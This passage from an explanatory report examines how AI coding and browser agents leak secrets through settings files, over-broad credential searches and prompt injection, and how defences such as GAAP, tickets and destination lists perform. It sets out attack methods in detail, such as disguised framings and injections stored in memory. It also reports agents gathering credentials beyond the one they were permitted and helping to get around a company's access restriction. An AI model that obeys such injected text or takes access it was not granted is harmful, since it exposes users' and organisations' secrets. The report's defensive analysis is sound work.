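Eini concludes that the agent can do no more damage than the user could do alone. For example, if a shop's customer convinces the agent to try to fetch a neighbour's orders, this should work no better than typing the neighbour's customer number into the web address, because the agent has no access to those orders either.

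The argument is strong for a company protecting its own servers. The consultancy's scoring service, for example, could check every request against the customer's subscription and ignore what any agent claims. Eini treats speed as the only real difference between an agent and its user, but that difference can matter. If some data was protected mainly because copying it by hand was tedious, an agent removes that protection.

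The argument gives the user much less reassurance. In the comments on *AI Agents Security*, Henry pointed out that an agent can do damage that the user could do but would not. The developer could send the cloud key to a stranger at any time but doesn't want to, while a steered agent with the same access might. Jason, another commenter, noted that other customers' product reviews could hijack a shopping agent. Whoever persuaded the agent would then not be the person harmed, so the fifth premise fails.

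Eini agreed that security problems remain, but separated risks to the user from risks to the system. If a grandmother buys gift cards for a caller posing as her grandson, she has a security problem, but her bank has one only if the caller could also fool a teller. This reply is fair, but it limits the conclusion to the service's own safety. The cloud key is already on the user's side of the boundary, so the conclusion doesn't cover it. Henry also worried about users who work inside the system, such as a developer with access to a company's live servers. The developer in the running example is such a user, and a leak of the cloud key would harm the team's customers too.

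Another objection is that a right to use a secret is not a right to copy it. Eini's premises treat access as something the user either has or lacks, but the consultancy wants to let the developer apply the method but not pass it on. On the laptop, the agent can indeed do nothing with the method that the developer could not do, though this doesn't help the consultancy.

The argument still fails if the agent runs on the consultancy's servers and reads the method there on a customer's behalf. The agent would then see more than the customer is allowed to see, which contradicts the second premise, and a customer who talked it into reciting the method would gain something new. Eini's rule suggests a remedy. In the shop example, the agent is allowed to learn whether a product is in stock but not how many are left. Likewise, the consultancy could give any agent that customers talk to only the findings,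 not the method. Customers could still try to infer the method from enough findings, but they could not get its text by asking the agent.

### Treating the model as fully malicious

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system first described in April that runs beside the harness on the user's machine. GAAP assumes an adversary who sees everything that enters the AI model and controls everything that comes out, including code and tool calls. The adversary may also run any of the outside services that the agent contacts. GAAP guarantees that this adversary learns no private user data except what the user has authorised for release to the model provider or to those services.

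The guarantee does not cover private data that the user types into a request, or the timing and order of requests. It covers only confidentiality, so an attacker may still change what the agent does, as long as no data leaks.

GAAP enforces permissions outside the model. When a user asks the agent to check in for a flight, for instance, the process is as follows:

1. The user makes the request without typing any private values. GAAP keeps items such as the date of birth in a local store and tells the model only their names.
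2. The model writes a plan, a short program made of tool calls and conditions.
3. GAAP runs the plan and looks up the values. It labels each one with its source and carries the label over to anything derived from it, including steps that depend on a condition involving private data.
4. Before a tool call sends labelled data out, GAAP consults a database of permissions. Each entry allows or denies the release of one item to one outside party.
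5. If no entry exists, GAAP pauses and asks the user, and normally saves the answer.

GAAP also treats the model provider as an outside party, so showing a value to the model needs permission. It records what each party has received, because an airline's confirmation might contain a passport number that the agent sent earlier. When GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with a labelled error, so an attacker learns nothing from the refusal. The guarantee therefore depends on GAAP's own code, the user's answers, and human-written notes on who receives the data each tool sends, but not on the model's behaviour.

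Stanley and colleagues ran seven injection attacks against each of 20 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP stopped every attack. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five succeeded on at least some tasks against each of two defences that rely on an AI model's judgement. The result is better evidence that GAAP's design works than that users will make safe choices, because the researchers set most permissions beforehand. If people accept GAAP's questions as readily as they accept Claude Code's, some data will leak with their formal consent.

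GAAP's protection reduced task success by up to 10% in tests that assumed the user approved every disclosure. It raised model fees for two standard sets of tasks from $28.25 to $80.78, mostly because the model writes long plans with branches that never run. The average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. GAAP interrupted the user an average of 1.5 times per task, compared with 3.8 times when it did not save answers. In one early task, saving answers reduced the number of questions from 57 to 7.

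### What a worst-case defence leaves out

A guarantee against a fully malicious model should also cover weaker adversaries. If no output from the model can release the data without permission, it doesn't matter whether an output results from a mistake, a stranger's text or the model's own aim. Stanley and colleagues count hallucinations, injections and deliberately corrupted models among the threats they cover. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide which threat is most likely, which is useful because some of the incidents of 2026 are hard to classify.

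But a design can assume the worst about the model and still have no defence against its user, so the user-directed agent is not one of the weaker cases. GAAP, for example, distrusts the model but trusts the user, who sets the permissions. It would treat the consultancy's method like any other file on the developer's laptop and let the developer authorise its release to anyone.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harm done through permitted actions. A permission specifies an item and a recipient but not a purpose, so permission to send the cloud key to the cloud company covers deleting a server as well as updating one. Several of the failures that Jha and colleagues recorded were of this kind, including loosening access controls and contacting third parties unasked. They consider it unclear how much defences built against adversaries help with such accidents. *RATION* (2026), which describes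 an access-control system for agents, addresses that gap by testing two of their fault scenarios with no malicious instruction.

People may also switch off a defence that slows tasks or keeps interrupting them, which removes its protection. Anthropic accepted a weaker assumption for this reason. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an AI model that judges risky actions, and Anthropic tuned it to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. Auto mode doesn't guarantee protection, but many people will use it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that it became the default for most plans on 14 August 2026.

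GAAP could not simply replace it on the developer's laptop, because Stanley and colleagues built GAAP for personal assistants that use tools with well-defined functions. Coding agents write shell scripts as they go, which makes their disclosures much harder to track.

The worst-case assumption is still reasonable for the cloud key, which the review does not need. It does little to protect the review method, because the model has to read the method to write the review. Under GAAP's rules, everything the model wrote after reading the method, including the review, would carry the method's label. The developer would therefore have to allow data with that label to be sent to every colleague meant to see the review, which would also let the agent send them the full text of the method.

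## Leaks with no attacker involved

The developer's cloud key could become public without anyone trying to steal it. In November 2026, two security companies, Apiiro and GitGuardian, counted thousands of passwords and keys that developers had accidentally published in a settings file written by Claude Code. These leaks most resemble those caused by an erring agent, although the harness and the developer also contribute.

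### From an approved command to a public repository

Claude Code asks before running most shell commands, and developers get tired of answering. The prompt therefore includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again". A secret can then become public in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a command with a secret in it. In an example from GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, the command fetches a list of closed issues and contains an access token for the site.
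2. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves the exact command, including the token, as a rule in a settings file in the project's folder.
3. The developer or the agent commits the file, which means recording it in the project's history with Git, a program that keeps track of versions of code.
4. Someone uploads the project to a public site such as GitHub, and the settings file goes with it.

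Saved rules can leak secrets when they record a whole command. Rules that cover a pattern, such as any command that runs the project's tests, are harmless.

Claude Code guards against the third step by adding the settings file, when it creates it, to a list of files that Git should ignore. But this list belongs to the developer's own Git settings on one computer. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, it does not protect a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that later becomes a repository, or a file that somebody has already committed. GitLab recommends adding the file to the project's own ignore list, which is shared along with the code.

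Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that because of this safeguard, people must have created the exposed files by hand and checked them in. Evidence from GitGuardian makes it unlikely that the files were created by hand. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the approval prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). That review doesn't show who committed the files, but Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, Claude had co-authored a commit that changed the file, so the agent often helped to publish the secrets as well as write them to the file.

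Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to Claude Code rather than to the model. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command in this way by default, according to *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026). A better model would still help if it kept secrets out of its commands. Apiiro recommends doing this with environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program. The saved command then contains the variable's name instead of the password.

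Cherny recommended auto mode instead of saved permissions, but agreed when a reader noted that auto mode could expose secrets in the same way. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Anthropic plans to prototype fixes, including basic secret scanning, which may not solve the problem. Users had been reporting the leaks since August 2025.

Secrets also leak outside GitHub. In April 2026, the security company Lakera monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files contained credentials, according to SecurityBrief. GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run software. One token appeared in 559 versions of a single image. Deleting the settings file from the original project would not remove these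 copies.

### Counting the leaks

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the settings file in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets. News reports often give the larger figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. That figure also includes secrets from older versions of the file, from settings files that teams share deliberately and from saved transcripts of agent sessions.

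More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. One was the owner's password for the database of a medical-records app. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also identified 63 organisations.

According to Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, Apiiro counted a string as a real secret if it was either a key in a known provider's format or a password next to a public server address, and an AI reviewer accepted it. This rule seems fairly strict, since it would leave out a password for a server on a private network. Apiiro did not test whether any of the credentials worked, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key did.

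Two widely used scanners missed many of these files. Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed the same 215 (19%). These scanners look for recognisable formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string. A password typed into a command can be an ordinary word, so they often miss it.

Apiiro has a commercial interest in this result, since its product page, *Secrets Security*, promotes its own secret detection and criticises scanners that match patterns. The comparison also favours Apiiro because its own method chose the 1,122 files. If its AI reviewer wrongly accepted a string as a secret, that counted as a miss for the scanners, but a secret that they caught and Apiiro overlooked was not counted. The general weakness is credible, although the exact miss rate is uncertain, because a program that recognises keys by their format is likely to miss a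 password that is an ordinary word.

GitGuardian's count is much higher. It searched everything uploaded to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026 and found 31,088 distinct credentials from these settings files, in 23,276 repositories. Apiiro measured what was still public on three days, so files that owners had since taken down probably explain much of the difference. GitGuardian also tested the credentials when it detected them, and 5,343 (17%) worked. GitGuardian sells secret detection too, but its count of working credentials depends less on judgement about what a secret looks like.

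The problem had already shrunk by the time these studies appeared. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen 92% to 959 in October. GitGuardian does not know why. Auto mode may have contributed after it became the default for most plans in August, because it leaves fewer prompts for users to approve permanently.

Like the Hush study of agents' configuration files, these counts cover only public files, so they don't show what share of Claude Code users have a password in their settings. The 1.1% figure is also an average across files of very different sizes. About one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The file grows as a developer permanently approves more commands, so a heavy user's risk is probably much higher than the average. Keeping the file private doesn't remove the risk,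 because it is plain text and malware searches for such files. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm and ran TruffleHog on its victims' files to find secrets.

### Do coding agents leak more than people?

The settings file accounts for only a small part of the secrets on GitHub. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. Over 1.2 million of them were for AI services, up 81%.

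Commits that Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked secrets at about twice the baseline rate. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple tool failure, because developers still decide what to accept and upload, and they can override an agent's warnings.

Commits made with an agent may also contain more code than those written by hand, or may belong to new projects being connected to outside services for the first time. Either would raise the number of secrets per commit even if the agent handled secrets as carefully as a person would. A fairer test would compare the same developers doing similar tasks with and without an agent. The doubled rate is good evidence that secrets leak more often where people use Claude Code, but weak evidence about how much of the increase the agent causes.

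GitGuardian also found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Hush did not test the credentials in its own sample, so GitGuardian's result gives a rough idea of what share of such secrets might work.

### Secrets that reach the model provider

A secret can leave the laptop without appearing on any public site. Roleke planted realistic secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents sent to their model providers. When asked to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. From one project, the agents sent only one secret on average, although several were available.

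This was one person's test, and an agent asked to help with setup will naturally look at configuration files. A narrower request, such as fixing a spelling mistake, might expose fewer secrets. But setting up a project is ordinary work, and nobody had asked the agents to look for credentials.

Some secrets enter the context even if the agent doesn't open a configuration file. Coding agents read an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, at the start of each session. Radware's *The New .env* points out that any secret in such a file enters the agent's context. Developers sometimes put credentials there for the agent to use, and the harness then sends them to the provider in every session.

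TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case reported by NordLayer, a network security company. A quality assurance engineer was using a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. Under the project's instructions, the assistant had to get a GitLab access token from a configuration file. The same file contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

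The assistant then came to a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It printed all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it reported that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, attributes such incidents partly to agents' failure to retain rules between sessions. That may explain why the assistant did not learn from earlier sessions, but it was also following the project's instructions when it went back to the same file. Putting the GitLab token in a separate file would have prevented most of the exposure. NordLayer observed the case with AI Scout, one of its own products, so it has a reason to publicise such incidents. A single case is also no evidence of how common they are.

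The case also shows a limit of Apiiro's advice. Environment variables keep a password out of a saved command, but an agent that can run commands can usually print the variables. A scanner may not stop this either. GitGuardian's ggshield checks prompts and tool calls in several coding agents and can block them if it finds a secret. It also checks tool output, but by then the action has happened and it can only notify the user, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026). A command to print every environment variable contains no secret, so ggshield would probably detect the passwords only in the output.

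### Taking a credential to finish a task

The assistant in NordLayer's case had permission to use one token but collected many other credentials while looking for it. This resembles the tests by Jha and colleagues, in which ordinary faults such as missing files often led to unsafe behaviour. When the expected file was missing, the assistant could have stopped and asked the engineer for the token. Instead, it searched more broadly, which nobody had forbidden but the engineer might well have refused to allow.

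Nothing in NordLayer's account suggests that the assistant was trying to obtain the other passwords. NordLayer reports no attempt to use them, and the assistant itself disclosed the leak. It probably printed everything because that was an easy way to look for one value. The provider still received the passwords, so the harm did not depend on the assistant's intent.

In a second NordLayer case, a company's MCP connection appeared to stop an employee's AI assistant from reading pages on Confluence, the company's internal documentation site. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The employee may only have wanted to save time, but this case is closer to a user-directed agent than to an erring one, because the employee, rather than the assistant, proposed going around a restriction that the company seemed to have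 set.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that agents took credentials on a larger scale in the July 2026 intrusion at the company and also reached internal datasets.

These cases differ greatly in seriousness, but in each one the agent could use access that nobody had granted for the purpose. A designer can check for that without determining what the agent intended, because a harness could record in advance whether the owner allowed this credential for this task. An agent that finds the cloud key during a code review would then have no permission to use it, even if the key would help. That rule is hard to enforce while the agent can read the key, because it can put the value into any command it is allowed to run.

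### What an agent finds when it searches

GitGuardian's most direct test of capability used a simulated GitHub repository with nine credentials planted in configuration files, the commit history and side branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The researchers asked an agent to find them. The agent was built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and had no dedicated secret scanner.

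Some prompts told the agent to find exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, the agent found eight of the nine secrets in every run where it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials. One key it recovered had been deleted in the commit right after the one that added it.

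The agent needed only Git and a standard text-search command, both of which an ordinary coding agent can run. The test is therefore strong evidence that finding secrets takes no special tools. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary assistant will do, because the framework was built for security testing, which is a good reason to look for exposed keys. The result also covers only runs in which the agent investigated. The AI model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test does not measure how often an agent would log in with them.

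An attacker's agent may not decline to use a leaked credential. In early November 2026, Microsoft disclosed an intrusion in which an agent using ARTEX found one on public GitHub and logged in with it. The agent began copying data from a store of keys and passwords five minutes after its search started. The leak may have been a mistake, but the owner would have had almost no time to correct it.

GitGuardian's results support designing systems as if an agent will find any secret it can read. The agent in the test missed one of nine secrets, and many ordinary tasks give an agent no reason to search, but the assumption is still sensible for deciding where to keep a secret. Moving the developer's cloud key to an unusual folder or an old branch would delay an agent by a few seconds at most, whereas storing it where the agent has no access would protect it even from a thorough search.

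The rule works less well after the agent has finished. Taken literally, it would require the developer to replace every readable credential after every session, which few people would do. The session log is a better guide because it shows which files the agent opened and what its commands printed. But if a secret has been on a public site, the developer's log cannot show who copied it. Apiiro therefore advises replacing every credential the settings file has ever held before cleaning up the repository.

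## Leaks caused by text from outsiders

An outsider may be able to get the developer's cloud key through prompt injection, without breaking into the laptop, because the agent can already read the key. The outsider puts text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email, a skill or a code comment, and the agent treats the text as an instruction.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. The developer would be the attacker in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

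### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The name comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form and the site's database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never runs the contents. David C argues that AI models may never have such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, whether that text is a command or a quotation.

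Harnesses put tags around each part of the context to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and developers train models to follow instructions from the user but not from tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They placed identical passages inside different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify each passage's tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then took messages that people had written to chatbots and tagged them as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, so their style outweighed the tag.

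This confusion also predicted whether an agent would leak a secret. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to have an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command the same but varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like the user's words, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like them. The probes cover only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may be better at telling sources apart.

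Newer models resist injections more often. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. According to Anthropic's announcement, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. The testers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text to the model in use. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, but still advises against relying on such resistance where an injection could do irreversible damage.

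An outsider can also succeed without giving the model instructions. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The agent ran a program that looked harmless, and the program loaded the attacker's code from downloaded files.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for when an injection can lead to theft. An agent is at risk if it can read private data, is exposed to text that an attacker may control, and can send data out. Anything that makes a web request can send data out, including loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. A single tool can meet all three conditions. For example, a GitHub connector could read private code, read public bug reports that anyone could file, and publish proposed changes.

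The developer's agent also meets all three when it reviews code with network access. Removing any one of them should stop a stranger from stealing the cloud key through an injection, but the drawbacks differ.

| Condition removed | How the developer could remove it | Effect on the cloud key | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Run the agent in a container without the key | The agent has no key to send | The team's code and the consultancy's method are still in the context, because the review needs them |
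| Exposure to outsiders' text | Let the agent read only what the team wrote | No stranger can give the agent an instruction | The agent cannot use the consultancy's skill, read public bug reports or look up documentation |
| A way to send data out | Block network access for the agent's tools | The key cannot reach a stranger, though the model provider may receive it | The agent can still damage files on the laptop, and cannot post its review |

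Removing the agent's access works well for the cloud key, because the agent can review the code without it. Excluding outsiders' text is the least practical option, because reviewing code often means reading what other people wrote.

Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is the easiest condition to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers.

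It is difficult, however, to block every route by which data can leave. Willison collects several failures from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to listed sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own, and researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. In the email program Superhuman, instructions injected through an email made the AI send private messages to an attacker's form on a permitted Google site. Another researcher learned a user's name, home city and employer from which links Claude opened, a route that Anthropic has since closed.

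The rule covers only theft. An injection that makes the agent delete the team's servers doesn't need to send the attacker anything.

### The Framing Gap experiment

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) built an experiment in which all three conditions hold. An agent has to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret that it may send only to one trusted host. The attacker controls the text of the page but cannot change the agent's instructions, call its tools or see the secret. In its single step, the agent either sends data somewhere or replies to the user.

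Rahman and Kim count a leak if the agent sends the secret to any other host or includes it in the reply. To exclude leaks that would have happened anyway, they count an attack as successful only if the agent leaks the secret after reading the attacker's page but not after reading a clean version of the page.

OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts with ten kinds of openly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then reworded the page so that the secret looked like a routine technical detail, such as a required checksum, or so that the attacker's host looked like the trusted one. With these disguised wordings, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of attempts overall and in every attempt with the two most effective wordings. Five of the six models in the study showed a large gap between the open and disguised wordings. In a separate run, removing the instruction to keep the secret raised GPT-4o's leak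 rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%. GPT-4o seems not to have refused because it treated the leak as part of its task.

The defences performed very differently against the reworded attacks:

| Defence | Model | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| A separate input channel for the web page | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected text | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
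| A planner that never sees the page, and a reader that never holds the secret | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |
| A list of permitted destinations | Any | 0% |
| An instruction that bans specific ways of disclosing the secret | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| The same instruction with the words "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% |
| A guard that searches outgoing data for the secret, when the attacker asks for it in encoded form | GPT-4o | 50.0% |
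| A guard that first decodes the data, when the attacker uses encodings it was not built for | GPT-4o | 33.3% |

Two runs of the same test could differ by about 13 percentage points, so these figures do not show that a separate channel is worse than no defence. But neither the channel nor SecAlign brought the rate close to zero. SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts at an ordinary injection in the same set-up, which suggests that it works against the attacks it was trained on but not against these.

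The destination list and the planner reached zero leaks by design, without having to detect an attack, though the list works only if it contains no site where the attacker can collect data. The planner chooses the tool calls and the reader summarises the page, so injected text never reaches the part that holds the secret. This arrangement still produced a useful summary in nine of ten runs on clean pages, but it would be harder to use where the plan depends on the page's content. The broad instruction also reached zero, but it is a poor defence to rely on because it fails when three words are removed.

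The leak rates are a poor guide to today's agents. GPT-4o and the small open models are far less capable than current ones, and the same kind of attack failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, for reasons Rahman and Kim could not determine. The comparison of defences should stay useful for longer, because a destination check works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

### A secret with one legitimate destination

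The task in the Framing Gap experiment didn't require the secret, so a program could treat any appearance of it in outgoing data as a leak. A code review doesn't require the developer's cloud key either, so the harness could block it in all outgoing data or, better, keep it away from the agent.

The repository token is harder to protect because it has to reach the code-hosting site and nowhere else. A rule has to check the destination as well as the value, but that is not enough, because strangers have accounts on the same site. The token is safe in a request's login field but not in a public comment. Rahman and Kim left this kind of secret for later work. Where destinations must stay open, they recommend tracking a value from its source, much as GAAP does with its labels, so that a monitor can block it even after the agent encodes it.

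*RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tests a closely related attack, which sends data to the task's own recipient. The attacker publishes a skill and controls all of its contents, but cannot change the user's task, the checking code or what the monitors observe. In one example, a skill drafts a report and emails it to the person named in the task. The malicious version also emails that person a file of credentials.

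Their defence is a "ticket" for each task. An AI model proposes it before the run, and the ticket can only narrow what the user's system already allows. Ordinary code then checks three conditions for each send e:

- **Recipient:** r(e) = s, meaning that the data goes to the recipient s named in the task.
- **Content:** c(x(e)) is true, meaning that the content x(e) passes a check for the expected result.
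- **Amount:** n(ρ) + n(e) ≤ L, meaning that this send and the earlier ones together stay within the task's limit L.

The report passes, but the credentials file fails the content check. The file also exceeds the limit if the task allows only one send and the report has already been sent.

Without a defence, every attack that an agent attempted got through. A fixed list of permitted destinations let 75% through, including every attempt that reused the task's recipient. Tickets let none through and blocked no legitimate work. Among scanners that inspect a skill before installation, Cisco's passed 18.3% of the malicious skills and rejected 20.0% of the harmless ones, while NVIDIA's passed only 1.7% of the malicious skills but rejected 53.3% of the harmless ones.

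Tickets suit tasks with a known recipient and a result that a program can check. Much of a coding agent's work is harder to specify in advance. A ticket could limit the developer's agent to posting one review in one place, but a program could hardly check whether the review paraphrased the consultancy's method.

### Outsiders whom the user lets in

Some publishers already distribute malicious skills. Gao and colleagues cite a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and a separate count of at least 1,184 malicious skills that have appeared on ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent. The consultancy is the victim if the developer copies its method, but it could also be an attacker, because its skill gives instructions to an agent that can read the cloud key.

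*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) calls such an attacker "untrusted-but-admitted". The user has enabled the route that carries the attacker's text, but does not personally trust the attacker. Besides skill publishers, this category includes members of a group chat, contacts the user barely knows, email senders, web page authors and the sources of imported memories. These attackers have no physical access to the machine, no administrator rights and no help from the model provider.

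Text from outsiders can also take effect long after it arrives. In Maloyan and Namiot's main example, an email recommends a daily health check for the computer and includes the attacker's web address. The agent saves a summary in its memory. Days later, the user asks for the health check from the email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker. The user asked for the job but cannot easily see where the address came from. In a small trial, a model set up the attacker's version in 19 of 20 attempts, even though its context included a warning about untrusted content. A two-stage version of the attack succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Maloyan and Namiot do not name the model and have not yet carried out their full measurement.

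Stored text complicates Willison's rule because a leak can occur even if the three conditions never hold at the same time. An agent could read a stranger's email while it has no access to secrets, then act on its saved summary once it has access. Clearing the context in between would not help if the summary remains in memory. Maloyan and Namiot propose recording the origin of everything the agent stores. A program outside the model would then block any consequential action that untrusted text may have influenced, unless the user approved that exact action. They have not measured how often this would interrupt someone whose agent reads email all day.

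A user may be unable to see what their agent read on a web page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an early test at the software company JFrog, in which a site showed people ordinary documentation but showed AI agents a page asking them to identify themselves with a key from the user's machine. The attack worked with all three models Zychlinski tried in the coding tool Cursor: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now old, but a user who checks a suspicious page today could still find nothing wrong with it.

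### Trust zones in a browser agent

A browser agent can easily meet all three conditions, because the browser is logged in to the user's accounts and strangers write most of the web. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones:

- **Chat context:** the conversation and the agent's other local data.
- **Third-party servers:** mainly the model provider's computers.
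- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites.

Each tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits names four kinds of unwanted movement. Among them, "injection" brings a stranger's text into the chat, "context in" brings in private data from a website, and "context out" sends data from the chat to the external network. These three correspond to Willison's three conditions. Trail of Bits combined them to steal data from several unnamed browser agents.

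Willison's rule has no counterpart to "reverse context in", where the agent uses data from the chat to change something on a website. In one attack, a web page caused the agent to log the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The user might then type private information into that account. The agent need not read or send a secret, so a monitor that only watches for secrets leaving the agent would miss the attack.

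For now, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, although this removes much of the agent's convenience. In the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website's scripts from reading another's data. The agent could make requests freely if its chat contained nothing from any website, but could contact only the site in question if the chat contained material from one. It could make no requests if the chat contained material from several sites, because nobody could tell which one had influenced it.

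This policy would stop a malicious page from taking data from another site. It might not stop one of Trail of Bits' own attacks, in which a direct message on Instagram led the agent to reveal the user's contacts. The agent could send those contacts to the attacker in an Instagram message, without accessing any other site.

### Why a list of outsiders is not enough

Rescorla and Korver describe an attacker by resources, but an outsider needs very few to steer an agent. David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The agent is a confused deputy, so once it obeys an outsider, what the outsider can take depends on the agent's authority. A stranger who comments on a bug report can therefore take as much as a criminal gang, though the gang may write more persuasive text.

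A table of parties can therefore understate what an outsider can do. The outsider in the running example has no account on the laptop, but under the default settings, an agent that obeys the outsider's text could open the cloud key, the repository token and the consultancy's method. The threat model should state, for each source of text, which secrets and tools the agent has while reading it, and which it may have later if it stores the text. It should also cover what the harness does with the agent's output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes cases where injection only delivered the attack, and the secrets leaked through the harness's decisions about what to approve and publish, even after repeated patches.

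The developer can limit what outsiders could reach, even though nobody can list everyone who might write a web page. Taking the cloud key away from the agent during reviews protects the key from every outsider. But the method has to stay in the context, so anyone who can add a comment to the code under review can ask the agent for it.

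## Users who direct their agents at a vendor's methods and code

The developer can tell the agent to print the consultancy's method, without hiding the request in a code comment. This reverses the usual threat model, in which the defences protect the user.

A customer is also harder to stop than a stranger. The developer controls the laptop and can try again after every refusal. If a guard stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The consultancy also cannot block the developer as it would a stranger, because it earns its income from the developer's requests.

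### A skill on the customer's machine or on the vendor's server

The consultancy could deliver its skill as a folder, or keep it on a server and sell the results. The folder needs only one file, SKILL.md, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), and its instructions are in ordinary language. Telling the agent to keep the method secret would not protect it, because the developer can open that file without the agent.

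Locking the folder would spoil the product. According to *SkillCODER* (2026), licensed copies of a skill have to stay usable, readable and editable, which also lets buyers resell them. A copy can be valuable, since individual agent capabilities already sell for between $50 and more than $5,000 a month. *SkillCODER* proposes watermarks, which could show whose copy leaked and so help the consultancy enforce its contract.

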